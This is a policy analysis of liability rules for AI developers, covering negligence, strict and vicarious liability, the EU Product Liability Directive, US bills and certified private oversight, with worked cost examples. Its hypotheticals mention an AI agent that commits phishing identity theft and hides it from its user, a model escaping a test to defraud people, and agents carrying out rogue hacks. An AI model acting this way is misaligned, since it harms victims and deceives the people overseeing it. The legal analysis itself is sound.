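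Ramakrishnan accepts that judges sometimes dismiss claims that an activity was too dangerous to carry on at all. He thinks they do so partly out of respect for social norms, under which a scenic drive is acceptable but releasing an AI system that might behave dangerously is not. He adds that jurors usually hear broad instructions about reasonable care that don't separate the decision to do something from how it is done.

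He also looked for an AI developer that had defended a lawsuit by saying nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour, and found none. In its answer to Adam Raine's parents, for example, OpenAI says GPT-4o passed thorough safety testing. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer that pleaded helplessness would invite punitive damages. He is probably right, but OpenAI's actual defence should worry Weil, because the parents may get nothing if a jury believes the company tested its model properly.

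The outcome of a negligence case can depend heavily on whether the court examines the release as a whole or market by market. In the ten-market version of the running example, the developer earned $550 million a year against $460 million in testing costs and expected harm. Jurors who considered the whole release could well find it reasonable, and the developer would pay nothing. If they considered only the least profitable market, which earned $10 million and caused $40 million of expected harm, they should find the release there careless unless the public gained a lot that the developer wasn't paid for. But the victim would need figures for each market and a judge willing to let the jury consider that market separately. Strict liability doesn't require this separate inquiry, because a developer that pays for the harm will leave that market on its own.

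Ramakrishnan therefore has the better argument about what negligence law allows, but Weil's view is probably closer to how courts will treat a product that is useful to most people and disastrous for a few.

### Which harms would count

Strict liability for every harm would produce some strange results. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet, and he doubts that any court would hold the developer liable for that alone.

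A narrower strict liability rule would cover only harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing a new pathogen, and not harm from capabilities like sending emails very quickly. Hacking is harder to classify because one model might be able to attack a power grid by itself, another might find flaws in sophisticated code, and a third might find flaws only in simple code. Ramakrishnan argues that the real difference between these models is how much risk each adds, and that negligence law already lets courts weigh that risk against the benefits. He adds that once many models can hack, releasing another might help defenders more than attackers.

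The Future of Life Institute bill avoids that problem by defining its scope mainly by the size of the harm. It would apply if a developer's models killed 100 people, seriously injured 500 or caused more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months, or if a model significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. This is easier to apply than a list of capabilities, but somewhat arbitrary. The families of 99 people killed by a model would have no claim under the bill until a hundredth person died, though they could still sue for negligence.

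Even under strict liability, victims have to prove that the model caused their loss, and this requirement could encourage riskier releases. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep logs of what each user did. If it publishes the weights instead, the victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan points out that under negligence a jury might find it careless to publish the weights, which gives the developer some reason not to. Strict liability removes that reason, because careful and careless developers owe the same once causation is proved.

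### Treating an AI agent like an employee

Under vicarious liability, employers pay for wrongs that their employees commit at work, even if they were careful in hiring and supervising those employees. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist during a shift, the cyclist can sue the delivery company. Applied to AI, the rule would make a developer or user pay when an AI agent does something that would be a tort if a person did it. It would not matter how careful the developer or user had been, but the victim would still have to show that the agent did something wrong.

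This approach could help victims of fraud, who get little from negligence law. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, Senate Bill 358, that works in much the same way. In his example, a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities through phishing emails and hides this from the user. Under the bill, the victims could hold the developer liable by proving that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any firm that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

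Some torts depend on what the wrongdoer intended or knew, and many people doubt that AI systems have mental states. The bill therefore presumes that the system had whatever state of mind a jury would infer from similar human conduct, unless the developer proves otherwise.

The comparison with employees does not fit every case. Employers are normally liable only for wrongs connected to the job. If a user sends an agent to buy party supplies and it defrauds a stranger in an unrelated conversation, Ramakrishnan thinks it would be a stretch to call the fraud part of its work. A downloaded model is not working for its developer either. He compares the developer to a charity that trains a teenager who later commits a tort while working for somebody else.

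It is also hard to judge whether a model's behavior was careless. A court could compare a diagnostic system's error rate with that of doctors, but once nearly all doctors use the system, their error rate is no longer an independent benchmark. If a general assistant that runs a house accidentally burns it down, there may be no suitable human to compare it with.

Victims could still bring negligence claims where the comparison fails. Ramakrishnan's more serious objection is that vicarious liability could encourage developers to choose less effective safeguards. Suppose a developer wants to keep criminals from using its model's hacking abilities. It can train the model to refuse suspicious requests, or verify users' identities before giving them a model that rarely refuses. Training makes the model itself behave more carefully, so it reduces the developer's vicarious liability more, even if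 identity checks would stop more attacks.

### The effect on the effective liability rate

Under strict liability for all harm, ordinary victims in the running example would no longer have to prove a defect or carelessness, but they would still have to sue and prove causation. Suppose three in four recovered damages, instead of one in four. Under vicarious liability, suppose only two in five did, because victims could not recover for mistakes that even a careful person would make.

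A rule limited to dangerous capabilities would probably not change the legal position of ordinary victims. The model bill probably wouldn't either, unless all 100 of the year's injuries were fatal.

| Rule | Expected payments to ordinary victims | Expected payment for the disaster | Effective liability rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | $25 million | $50 million | 12.5% |
| Strict liability for dangerous capabilities only | $25 million | $50 million | 12.5% |
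| Vicarious liability | $40 million | $50 million | 15% |
| Strict liability for all harm | $75 million | $50 million | about 21% |

Strict liability does not raise the payment for the disaster if victims would win anyway, because making claims easier to win does not give the developer more than $50 billion to pay with. If some victims would otherwise lose, perhaps because nobody could prove that the developer had guarded a stolen model carelessly, strict liability could only restore the expected payment to $50 million.

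This limits what strict liability can do for safety. If every ordinary victim recovered in full, the developer would expect to pay $150 million a year. The $60 million testing programme would cut that by a third, saving $50 million, so the developer still wouldn't buy it. A safeguard that halved the size of the disaster to $250 billion would prevent $250 million of expected harm a year but save the developer nothing, because it would still owe five times what it has. Weil proposes punitive damages to deal with this limit in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*.

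## The view that legislatures should set the rule, in Europe and the United States

A legislature could adopt any of these rules without waiting for a suitable lawsuit. It could also charge developers for risk before any harm occurs, which judges deciding individual cases cannot do. The European Union has rewritten its product liability law to cover software and AI, effective 9 December 2026. American lawmakers have proposed several liability laws for AI and passed a few narrow ones.

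### The case for a statute

Judges can rule only on the disputes that reach them, and most disputes end earlier. About one in a hundred US federal civil cases goes to trial, and *Garcia* settled before any appeals court could review it. Even a good argument may take years to become law; Traynor's argument for strict liability took 19.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a July 2026 model bill for US states, cites inconsistent court rulings as a reason to legislate. It argues that the inconsistency leaves injured people without reliable remedies and developers without a clear incentive to prevent harm. A statute can settle the rule for everyone before a developer decides how much to spend on safety.

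But legislatures are slow too. The European Commission proposed the new product liability rules in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the rules cover only products marketed more than four years after the proposal. Judges will then need years to interpret them.

### What counts as a product, and who made it

The new law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces one from 1985. Each of the 27 member states must pass a national law to match it, and that law generally can't be stricter or more lenient. The directive lists software as a product. The text that Parliament and Council approved, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), includes recitals, which are explanatory paragraphs that help judges interpret the rules. The recitals treat AI systems as software, even if customers use them through the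 cloud.

This mostly settles whether an app is a product or a service in the EU, a question American courts are still arguing over. Some dispute remains because the recitals exclude information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of an Austrian newspaper that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who did so had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot that gave the same advice would be a harder case, because the software that produces the advice is itself a product.

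The European Union treats a firm as a manufacturer if it develops a product, has someone else make it, or sells it under its own brand. The maker of a defective component is also liable, and the victim can demand the full amount from either the manufacturer or the component maker. In the medical-app example, the victims could pursue the large developer for all $50 million if its model was defective, and no licence terms could prevent this. If the developer is based outside the EU, its importer or European representative may also have to pay.

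The rules exempt free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that posts a model's weights online would normally be exempt. A company that gives weights away to promote its paid services probably would not be, since the recitals treat even products supplied in a sponsorship campaign as commercial. If a business builds an exempt model into its own app, the business, not the model's author, is liable for the model's defects.

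The Directive also covers some harm that happens without a sale, because it applies to a firm that makes a product for its own use once the firm first uses it commercially in the Union. If a developer put an unreleased agent to work in its Dublin office and the agent injured someone, the victim might have a claim. The same agent running only in San Francisco would probably fall outside the rules. The Directive probably also excludes harm from a product stolen before release, because the recitals exempt a maker that can prove someone else took the product out of the manufacturing process against the maker's will.

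### Defects that appear after release

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. This standard resembles the American consumer expectations test and does not require claimants to propose an alternative design. Developers also cannot make a dangerous product legally safe by attaching a long list of warnings.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive requires courts to take into account a product's ability to keep learning. Under its recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should "remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". This is close to the liability Weil wants for failures that nobody can predict, but the claimant must still prove a defect.

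Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after they released the product. They lose this defence if the cause was software, an update or the lack of a safety update within their control, and control lasts as long as they can supply updates. If a developer changes its chatbot in March so that it agrees with users more readily, and in April the chatbot encourages a teenager's self-harm, the developer cannot use the defence, just as if it had launched the chatbot that way. A chatbot on the developer's own servers may never leave its control. It is less certain whether downloaded weights remain within the developer's control, because it can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it.

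The rules cover products that first reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which left products launched on that day under neither the old law nor the new one, and lawmakers corrected it in May. An older chatbot stays under the 1985 law until an update or its own learning substantially modifies it. Switching to a much more capable model would probably qualify, but a small bug fix would not.

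### Which losses count

Only individuals can claim, and they can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data they do not use professionally. A child who develops a diagnosed anxiety disorder after abusive conversations with a chatbot could therefore sue, even without a physical injury.

Neither the organisations whose systems Claude entered during Anthropic's tests nor people who lost only money could use these rules. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. A company selling an agent under its own brand will be strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses their savings. Victims whom the rules don't cover would need a claim under contract or some other national law.

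The rules for very large losses have changed more. The 1985 law let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from a single defect, and Germany set its cap at €85 million. With a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of disaster, a developer facing that cap would expect to pay €85,000 a year under German product law. The new rules allow no caps, so the developer in the running example would expect to pay $50 million, limited only by its assets. The difference is smaller in practice, because German victims could already avoid the cap by proving negligence.

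### Evidence and presumptions

Claimants must prove the defect, their damage and the causal link between them, but European Union law helps them prove each one. A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. It can also make a developer compile scattered records and present them in a form an outsider can understand.

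American claimants already have broad access to an opponent's documents, unlike many European claimants. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national laws, notes that the Belgian government has admitted that the new disclosure duty goes beyond Belgium's existing rules. It also warns companies that many member states do not protect communications with in-house lawyers from disclosure.

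A court must presume that a product is defective in any of three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence the court ordered.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction, so Gladys Escola would have had an easy case. Urging a teenager to kill himself may also count as an obvious malfunction in a chatbot, but helping a terrorist probably would not, because the recitals tie foreseeable use to lawful behaviour.

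Failing to build in the logs that the law requires counts as breaking a mandatory safety rule, which could matter a great deal for AI. But the EU has postponed much of the AI Act, its main AI regulation, so fewer such rules apply to developers for now.

If a claimant establishes a defect and her injury is of a kind that the defect typically causes, the court also presumes causation. A further presumption applies when proof would be excessively difficult despite disclosure. Suppose an AI system tells a man with chest pains to stay at home, and he dies. His widow receives the test results but cannot explain why the model gave that answer. The court will still presume a defect if she shows that the system was likely to be defective, perhaps because it misjudged similar patients, and will presume causation if she also shows that the defect was a likely cause of his death.

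The presumption helps European claimants more than it would help Americans. According to the recitals, national courts in Europe often demand a high degree of probability. American claimants need only show that their account is more probable than not. If European judges read "likely" to mean more probable than not, the presumption would give European claimants roughly the same standard of proof that Americans already have.

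The developer can rebut every presumption. If it can prove that the suicide safeguard would have saved only four victims in ten, it can rebut the presumption of causation, and the families may still recover nothing. The presumptions help claimants most when nobody has good evidence, which gives developers a reason to test safeguards themselves.

### The development-risk defence

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a developer cannot defend itself by saying it did not know about a published paper.

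Many AI failures will not fit this defence, because it protects a developer that could not have discovered a defect, but not one that knew about a defect and could not fix it. Developers know, for example, that chatbots invent facts. The defence might work better for a dangerous ability that no existing test could reveal. But it takes into account knowledge gained while the developer controls the product, so it would weaken if researchers found the problem and the developer left the model running.

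Member states can exclude or limit the defence. Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. A country could also abolish it for one category, such as frontier models, if it could justify doing so in the public interest. That would bring its law closer to Weil's proposal, although victims would still have to show a defect.

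### Which countries have passed their laws

Less than four months before the 9 December deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other countries had prepared drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest ahead. Spain, Portugal, Greece, Luxembourg and Malta had made no known public progress.

Germany has since updated its product liability law. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, reported that parliament had scheduled the final vote for 8 October, and a press release from the governing coalition, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), announced that the law had passed that week. It covers apps, other software and AI systems from 9 December, according to Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament five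 days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

The delays matter because a victim generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until her country has put it into national law. Judges must interpret existing law to match the directive where they can, and she may be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay. Until the late countries act, Europeans injured by the same model may have different rights depending on the country.

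### What the presumptions would do to the liability rate

In the running example, one ordinary victim in four recovers. Suppose this is because half of victims sue and half of those win. If the presumptions raised the success rate to three in four, and the better odds led two-thirds of victims to sue, half of all victims would recover. A higher success rate alone could not easily achieve this, because if still only half of victims sued, every claimant would have to win.

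More suits are plausible, because the Directive lets others bring claims on victims' behalf and lets insurers that have paid a victim take over the victim's claim. A health insurer with hundreds of similar cases has more reason to sue than a single patient does. But many Europeans pay little for medical care, so they have less to sue for.

If half of ordinary victims recovered damages, the effective liability rate would rise from 12.5% to about 17%, as in the earlier calculation for American product law. The developer still would not buy the $60 million testing programme, which would save it about $33 million in payments instead of $25 million. Its incentives would also become more uneven, because preventing a dollar of ordinary harm would save it 50 cents instead of 25, while preventing a dollar of harm from the disaster would still save it 10 cents.

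The limits on recoverable losses would reduce the rate further if some of the ordinary harm were financial. If 20 of the 100 victims had lost savings to a fraudulent agent instead of being injured, only 40 would recover damages. The developer would then expect to pay $90 million, a rate of 15%.

The same limits might make no difference in the disaster. If businesses suffered half of the $500 billion loss, they could not claim under the Directive, but individuals' claims for the other $250 billion would still exhaust the developer's assets.

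### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for people who would have to prove fault. It would have covered claims that the product rules exclude, including claims against businesses that use AI carelessly, and claims for purely financial losses or discrimination where national law already allowed a remedy. It would not have created a new right to compensation.

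It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. It would also have let them presume a link between a defendant's carelessness and an AI system's output. To get this presumption, a claimant would have had to prove the carelessness, and show that it had probably influenced the output and that the output had caused her loss. For systems outside the high-risk category, the presumption would have applied only if the judge thought the link excessively difficult to prove.

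This would have helped the user in the earlier example, who got dangerous advice from a chatbot after its developer skipped a week of safety tests. Ramakrishnan relies on judges to relax the rules of proof in such a case. The directive would have given them a common rule for doing so, but it would not have raised the damages.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The decision was part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

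Recent hacks by AI agents have revived the argument. In the European Parliament in October 2026, the Maltese socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a new liability act to cover testing and development too. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) also discusses the gaps with Brando Benifei, an Italian socialist member.

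Kokalari's reply does not deal with compensation. The AI Act lets regulators fine companies, but it gives no right to damages to a business whose records an agent deletes. Without the second directive, that business has to rely on its own country's negligence or contract law.

### American bills and laws

The AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) would do by federal statute much of what Sharkey wants courts to do. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people and attorneys general sue developers on grounds such as defective design and failure to warn. Its definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury, so it would cover some victims whom the European rules leave out. States could keep stronger protections. The bill has not become law and will lapse when the present Congress ends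 in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

California has two narrower laws, both in force since January 2026. One of them, AB 316, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. The law may change the outcome of few cases, since Ramakrishnan found no developer making a similar defence.

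SB 243 regulates companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and the procedure must include referrals to crisis services. If they know a user is a child, they must remind the child at least every three hours to take a break. Someone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of her actual loss or $1,000 per violation, plus lawyer's fees.

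This would help the parents in the earlier chatbot example, because the law itself specifies a safeguard the company should have had. They would still have to show that the violation caused their son's death.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill goes further than either law. It would make every frontier model a product and its developer a manufacturer, even if customers used the model only through the cloud. The developer could not defend itself by showing that the model acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design, whereas AB 316 allows arguments about foreseeability. Contracts requiring other firms to cover the developer's liability would have no force.

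Courts would use the state's existing tests for a defect, but they would also consider how well the developer tested the model, protected its weights and made it possible for people to stop it. Developers would have to keep safety records for six years, and a judge could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them. The bill would cover new harm from old models, unlike the European rules, which depend on when the product reached the market.

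No state has to adopt any of this. The bill would treat harmful outputs as part of the product, which would avoid Judge Conway's distinction between an app's design and its ideas. But a state legislature cannot override the First Amendment or Section 230, so developers could still raise those defences.

In September 2026 a bipartisan group of senators called for companies that make or use advanced models to face civil and criminal liability if someone misuses the models. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that the senators wanted to give companies more incentive to stop cyberattacks by rogue agents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc, but neither idea is law.

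### Proposals to limit liability

Statutes can reduce liability as well as increase it. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from some lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish information about their models. Some scholars propose a related bargain, in which developers would accept government oversight in exchange for a safe harbour. Like the AI LEAD Act, the bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

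Suppose that 20 of the 100 ordinary injuries in the running example happened through doctors, and that the RISE Act blocked all of those claims. Five fewer victims would recover damages, and the effective liability rate would fall from 12.5% to just under 12%. Total harm would stay the same unless doctors became more careful.

Congress could also pre-empt state laws, which would stop states from enforcing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot itself repeal a state law.

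A law written specifically for AI is probably more vulnerable to federal pre-emption than ordinary negligence law, which applies to everyone. States that put clearer rules into an AI statute may therefore make those rules easier for Congress to pre-empt.

### Whether any of these measures charges for risk

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What sets the payment |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies to products marketed from 9 December, though some countries are late | The victim's loss |
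| AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn | The victim's loss |
| AI LEAD Act | Not enacted | Mainly the victim's loss |
| California AB 316 | In force | No new payment, only the loss of a defence |
| California SB 243 | In force | The victim's loss or $1,000 per violation |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | A template for states | The victim's loss |
| Senators' push | A proposal | Depends on the drafting |

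Suppose the developer in the running example operates its model for a year and the disaster does not happen. The expected harm from the disaster alone was $500 million, but none of the enacted laws would charge the developer for creating that risk. A product's danger affects whether it counts as defective, so a riskier model is more likely to lead to liability once it injures someone, but the danger does not change the payment for a given injury.

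The $1,000 minimum in SB 243 is a partial exception, because it can exceed the victim's loss. If 100,000 users each proved a trivial injury from a single violation, the operator would owe $100 million. But the minimum per violation is the same whether the missing safeguard created a small danger or a serious one, and a user who was not injured could not claim it.

Criminal liability, by contrast, could apply even when no harm occurs. The law already punishes drunk drivers who hit nobody, and Congress could fine developers for reckless testing that caused no damage. Such a fine would vary with risk only if Congress tied its size to the danger.

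The EU rules allow something closer to a charge paid before any harm occurs. Member states may, but need not, set up schemes to compensate victims when the liable company is insolvent, preferably without using public revenue. A country could fund its scheme through contributions from AI developers and charge more for models that pose a greater danger. Developers would then pay every year, including years without an accident.

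## The view that contract and regulation should do most of the work

Most product liability rules depend on injured people suing. In 2025 Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, argued that lawsuits are a poor way to govern frontier AI and that contracts and certified private oversight would work better. Other critics accept a role for lawsuits but think courts act too late to prevent a catastrophe, so they want requirements that developers must meet before release.

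Ball has since become more favorable to tort liability. His *Be It Enacted* mentions a "change of heart regarding the common law", and his draft *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* describes tort as better suited to AI than fixed rules or licensing. But his earlier objections still need an answer.

### The objection to juries

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, objects that tort is expensive. Only about half of the money reaches victims, compared with about 85% in a federal scheme for people injured by vaccines. In the running example, the developer pays $25 million a year for ordinary injuries, so victims would receive about $12.5 million. That makes tort a poor way to compensate people, but the lost money matters less for deterrence, because the developer's incentive depends on what it pays.

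Unpredictability is probably the more serious problem. Juries award very different sums for similar injuries, and in the 1980s uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, day-care providers and towns struggling to buy insurance. Ball expected judges and juries with no technical expertise to set the first real safety standards for AI, on whatever subject reached court first. He thought one bad ruling could set American developers back by months in their competition with China. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* also warns that inexpert judges could shape the technology in ways nobody intended.

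Ball's main concern was misuse by customers. If a fraudster cheats thousands of people by phone, the victims can't sue the phone company, and Ball thought AI would become a similar platform. Negligence depends on what harm a developer could reasonably foresee, but people can use intelligence for almost anything. He imagined a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives the drinker human intelligence. He argued that nobody would sell the water if the seller were liable for everything the drinkers did afterwards.

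The comparison with phone companies is weaker than it looks, because a developer can train its model to refuse fraudsters and can watch for suspicious accounts. Ball wanted developers to take such measures. He also accepted that a developer should face tort liability if its model escapes from a test and defrauds people. But he opposed letting juries decide how much care a developer must take to prevent misuse.

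He also feared that victims would sue the richest company instead of the most blameworthy one. His example was Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built partly on a model from Anthropic. Anthropic would be the easiest target for anyone Manus harmed, however small its share of the blame.

### Contracts and the people outside them

Ball's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* proposes that AI companies and their business customers divide ordinary losses by contract. AI systems on each side would negotiate the terms according to the risk. A florist using an agent for routine paperwork might get a promise to cover millions of dollars in losses, while a hospital would get less generous terms. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, as they do for insurance policies, and developers would have to publish enough about their models for customers to judge them. In return, developers would gain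 protection from tort claims.

Relying on contracts could benefit customers. Suppose 40 of the 100 ordinary victims in the running example are customers, and their contracts compensate them in full. The developer would pay $40 million a year for ordinary injuries instead of $25 million. The other 60 victims, who have no contract with anyone, would get nothing.

A reader's reply to Ball's essay objects that the hard question is what a careless developer owes an injured stranger. Ball suggested that contracts could include compensation for bystanders, but neither party has much reason to be generous to someone outside the negotiation. A legislature could require this compensation, but it would then be setting the liability rule itself.

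Ball also conceded that contracts would not suit catastrophes, such as a pandemic that a drug company's AI research starts by accident. If the protection from tort claims covered the disaster in the running example, the developer's $40 million would be less than 7% of the harm it is expected to cause. If disaster victims could still sue, the total would rise to $90 million, or 15%.

### Protection in return for certified oversight

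Ball's *Framework* proposes a different bargain for developers of frontier models. It adapts the idea of licensed private regulators that compete for clients. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) presents the latest version of that idea.

A legislature would set up a commission to license these private bodies. Each body would write safety and security standards and audit its member developers once a year. Membership would be voluntary. Victims could not bring tort claims against a certified developer for harm caused by customers' misuse. The developer would lose this protection if it was deceitful, reckless or grossly negligent, and it would stay liable for harm from its own use of its models.

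Developers might choose the most lenient certifier. To discourage this, the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would remove the protection from every developer it had certified. A careful company would then have a reason to avoid a lax certifier with reckless clients.

Whether developers would join depends on how much liability they face outside the scheme. Suppose half of the developer's expected payments in the running example come from customer misuse, and certification requires the $60 million testing programme. Outside the scheme, the developer skips testing and expects to pay $75 million a year. Inside it, testing cuts those payments to $50 million, and the scheme's protection halves that to $25 million. Adding the cost of testing brings the total to $85 million, so the developer stays out.

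If half of ordinary victims could recover, staying out would cost the developer $100 million and joining would cost about $93 million, so it would join. Its effective liability rate would be about 8%, but expected harm would fall by $200 million a year. A lower liability rate can therefore accompany a safer model if the developer has to earn the lower rate.

An article in The Dispatch points out that this bargain attracts developers only because courts are unpredictable. If courts became clear and lenient, few developers would pay for certification, although Ball thought certification would also help them win cautious corporate customers. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that protection for meeting a standard weakens the incentive to exceed it, which could freeze safety practices while they are still immature. Ball hoped that competing bodies would keep improving their standards, but they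 might compete on price instead.

### Rules before release

Van der Merwe and colleagues would prefer to have both tort law and regulation for frontier AI, but would choose regulation if they could have only one. They would keep tort law partly because companies may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. But a tort claim can take years or even decades to reach judgment. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that AI was involved, and judges sometimes limit liability for enormous harms because they think full liability would be unfair.

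Liability also deters only developers that recognise the danger. Suppose five developers build models that each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster, but the developers' estimates of that chance range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The developer with the lowest estimate is the most likely to release its model. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins the auction. A safety test that every developer must pass does not depend on these estimates.

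Ramakrishnan defends negligence against other tort rules but too concludes that frontier AI urgently needs regulation before release. His main worry is that liability discourages developers from looking for harm. Suppose an internal study would show that a model often gives dangerous medical advice, and would raise the share of ordinary victims who recover damages from one in four to three in four. The developer's payments to them would rise from $25 million to $75 million, so it may prefer not to do the study. This problem is worse for AI than for most products because outsiders depend heavily on developers to discover the risks.

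A developer facing ruin may also become more reckless. If it has $50 billion and already expects to owe $60 billion, another accident would cost it little, while a successful new model might save the company. Ramakrishnan calls this "gambling for resurrection."

Legislatures could reduce these problems by adding damages when a developer fails to investigate or disclose harm. They could also make directors personally liable for a catastrophe if the company had not hired independent auditors. Ramakrishnan doubts these changes would be enough. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce risks, and to give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do.

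### Whether regulators know enough

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so no agency can write rules that would ensure safety, short of a ban. Agencies know less than the companies they regulate, so some rules would be too strict and others too lax. Weil thinks developers would adopt the clearly worthwhile precautions anyway if they expected to pay for harm. Strict liability would also reward them for inventing better precautions, whereas a rule gives a company no reason to improve once it has complied.

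In the running example, a regulator could safely require the testing programme. If it also required the monitoring programme, which costs more than the harm it prevents, society would be $50 million a year worse off than with testing alone, though still better off than with neither. Without a regulator, a developer facing a liability rate of 100% would buy only the testing programme, but at a rate of 12.5% it would buy neither.

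Weil's claim that liability adjusts to risk therefore depends on raising the rate, which he would do through punitive damages after near misses. He argues that a jury would estimate the danger better than a regulator because it would already have seen how the system failed. He is less troubled by slow courts because a legislature could announce the rule in advance, and the expectation of liability is what changes behaviour.

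He admits that this works badly if a smaller accident is unlikely to come before the catastrophe. Tort law also can't hold a company liable for publishing a model that helps its rivals catch up and pushes others to take less care, so he would consider regulating open releases directly. Regulation seems better for requiring precautions whose value is obvious, while liability seems better for encouraging companies to develop new ones.

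### Whether liability slows innovation

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, use a simple model to show why liability can either slow innovation or speed it up. A product earns b, injures someone with probability r, and costs the firm an expected H in lawsuits if it does. Replacing an old product (O) with a new one (N) changes the firm's profit by

(b<sub>N</sub> − b<sub>O</sub>) + (r<sub>O</sub> − r<sub>N</sub>)H

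Higher liability makes the switch more attractive if the new product is safer, because the second term is then positive, and less attractive if it is riskier. Suppose a new version of the model in the running example would cause 60 ordinary injuries a year instead of 100. The improvement would save the developer $10 million a year if one victim in four recovers damages, and $40 million if all do.

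Evidence from medicine is mixed. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) studied laws that limited doctors' liability. *Punishing Robots* reports that caps on damages for harms such as pain and suffering reduced medical device patents by 15% on average. Doctors who had less to fear from lawsuits apparently wanted fewer devices that helped them avoid mistakes.

Fear of liability led suppliers to stop selling to implant makers in general. Vitek, which made jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material. DuPont won every case, but the litigation took ten years and cost over $40 million. DuPont's revenue from these implants was only a few thousand dollars.

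In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after the bankruptcy. They left out jaw and breast implants, the products directly involved in the lawsuits. Implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from most of this liability, and implant patents began to recover four to five years later.

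Lawsuits against the manufacturers themselves did less lasting damage. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. During major litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, a defendant became about 40% less likely to apply to the Food and Drug Administration for approval of a new product in the same category. Rivals in that category slowed down too, but less. Other categories were unaffected, the firms did not patent less, and the rate of new products recovered soon after the litigation ended. The devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were also safer.

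An AI developer could be exposed to lawsuits much as DuPont was in the implant case. It sells the same model to many small businesses, some of which would go bankrupt after a serious accident and leave the developer as the obvious target. The developer might respond by refusing to supply medical start-ups. But DuPont could leave the implant market with little effect on the company, whereas selling access to models is central to many AI developers' business.

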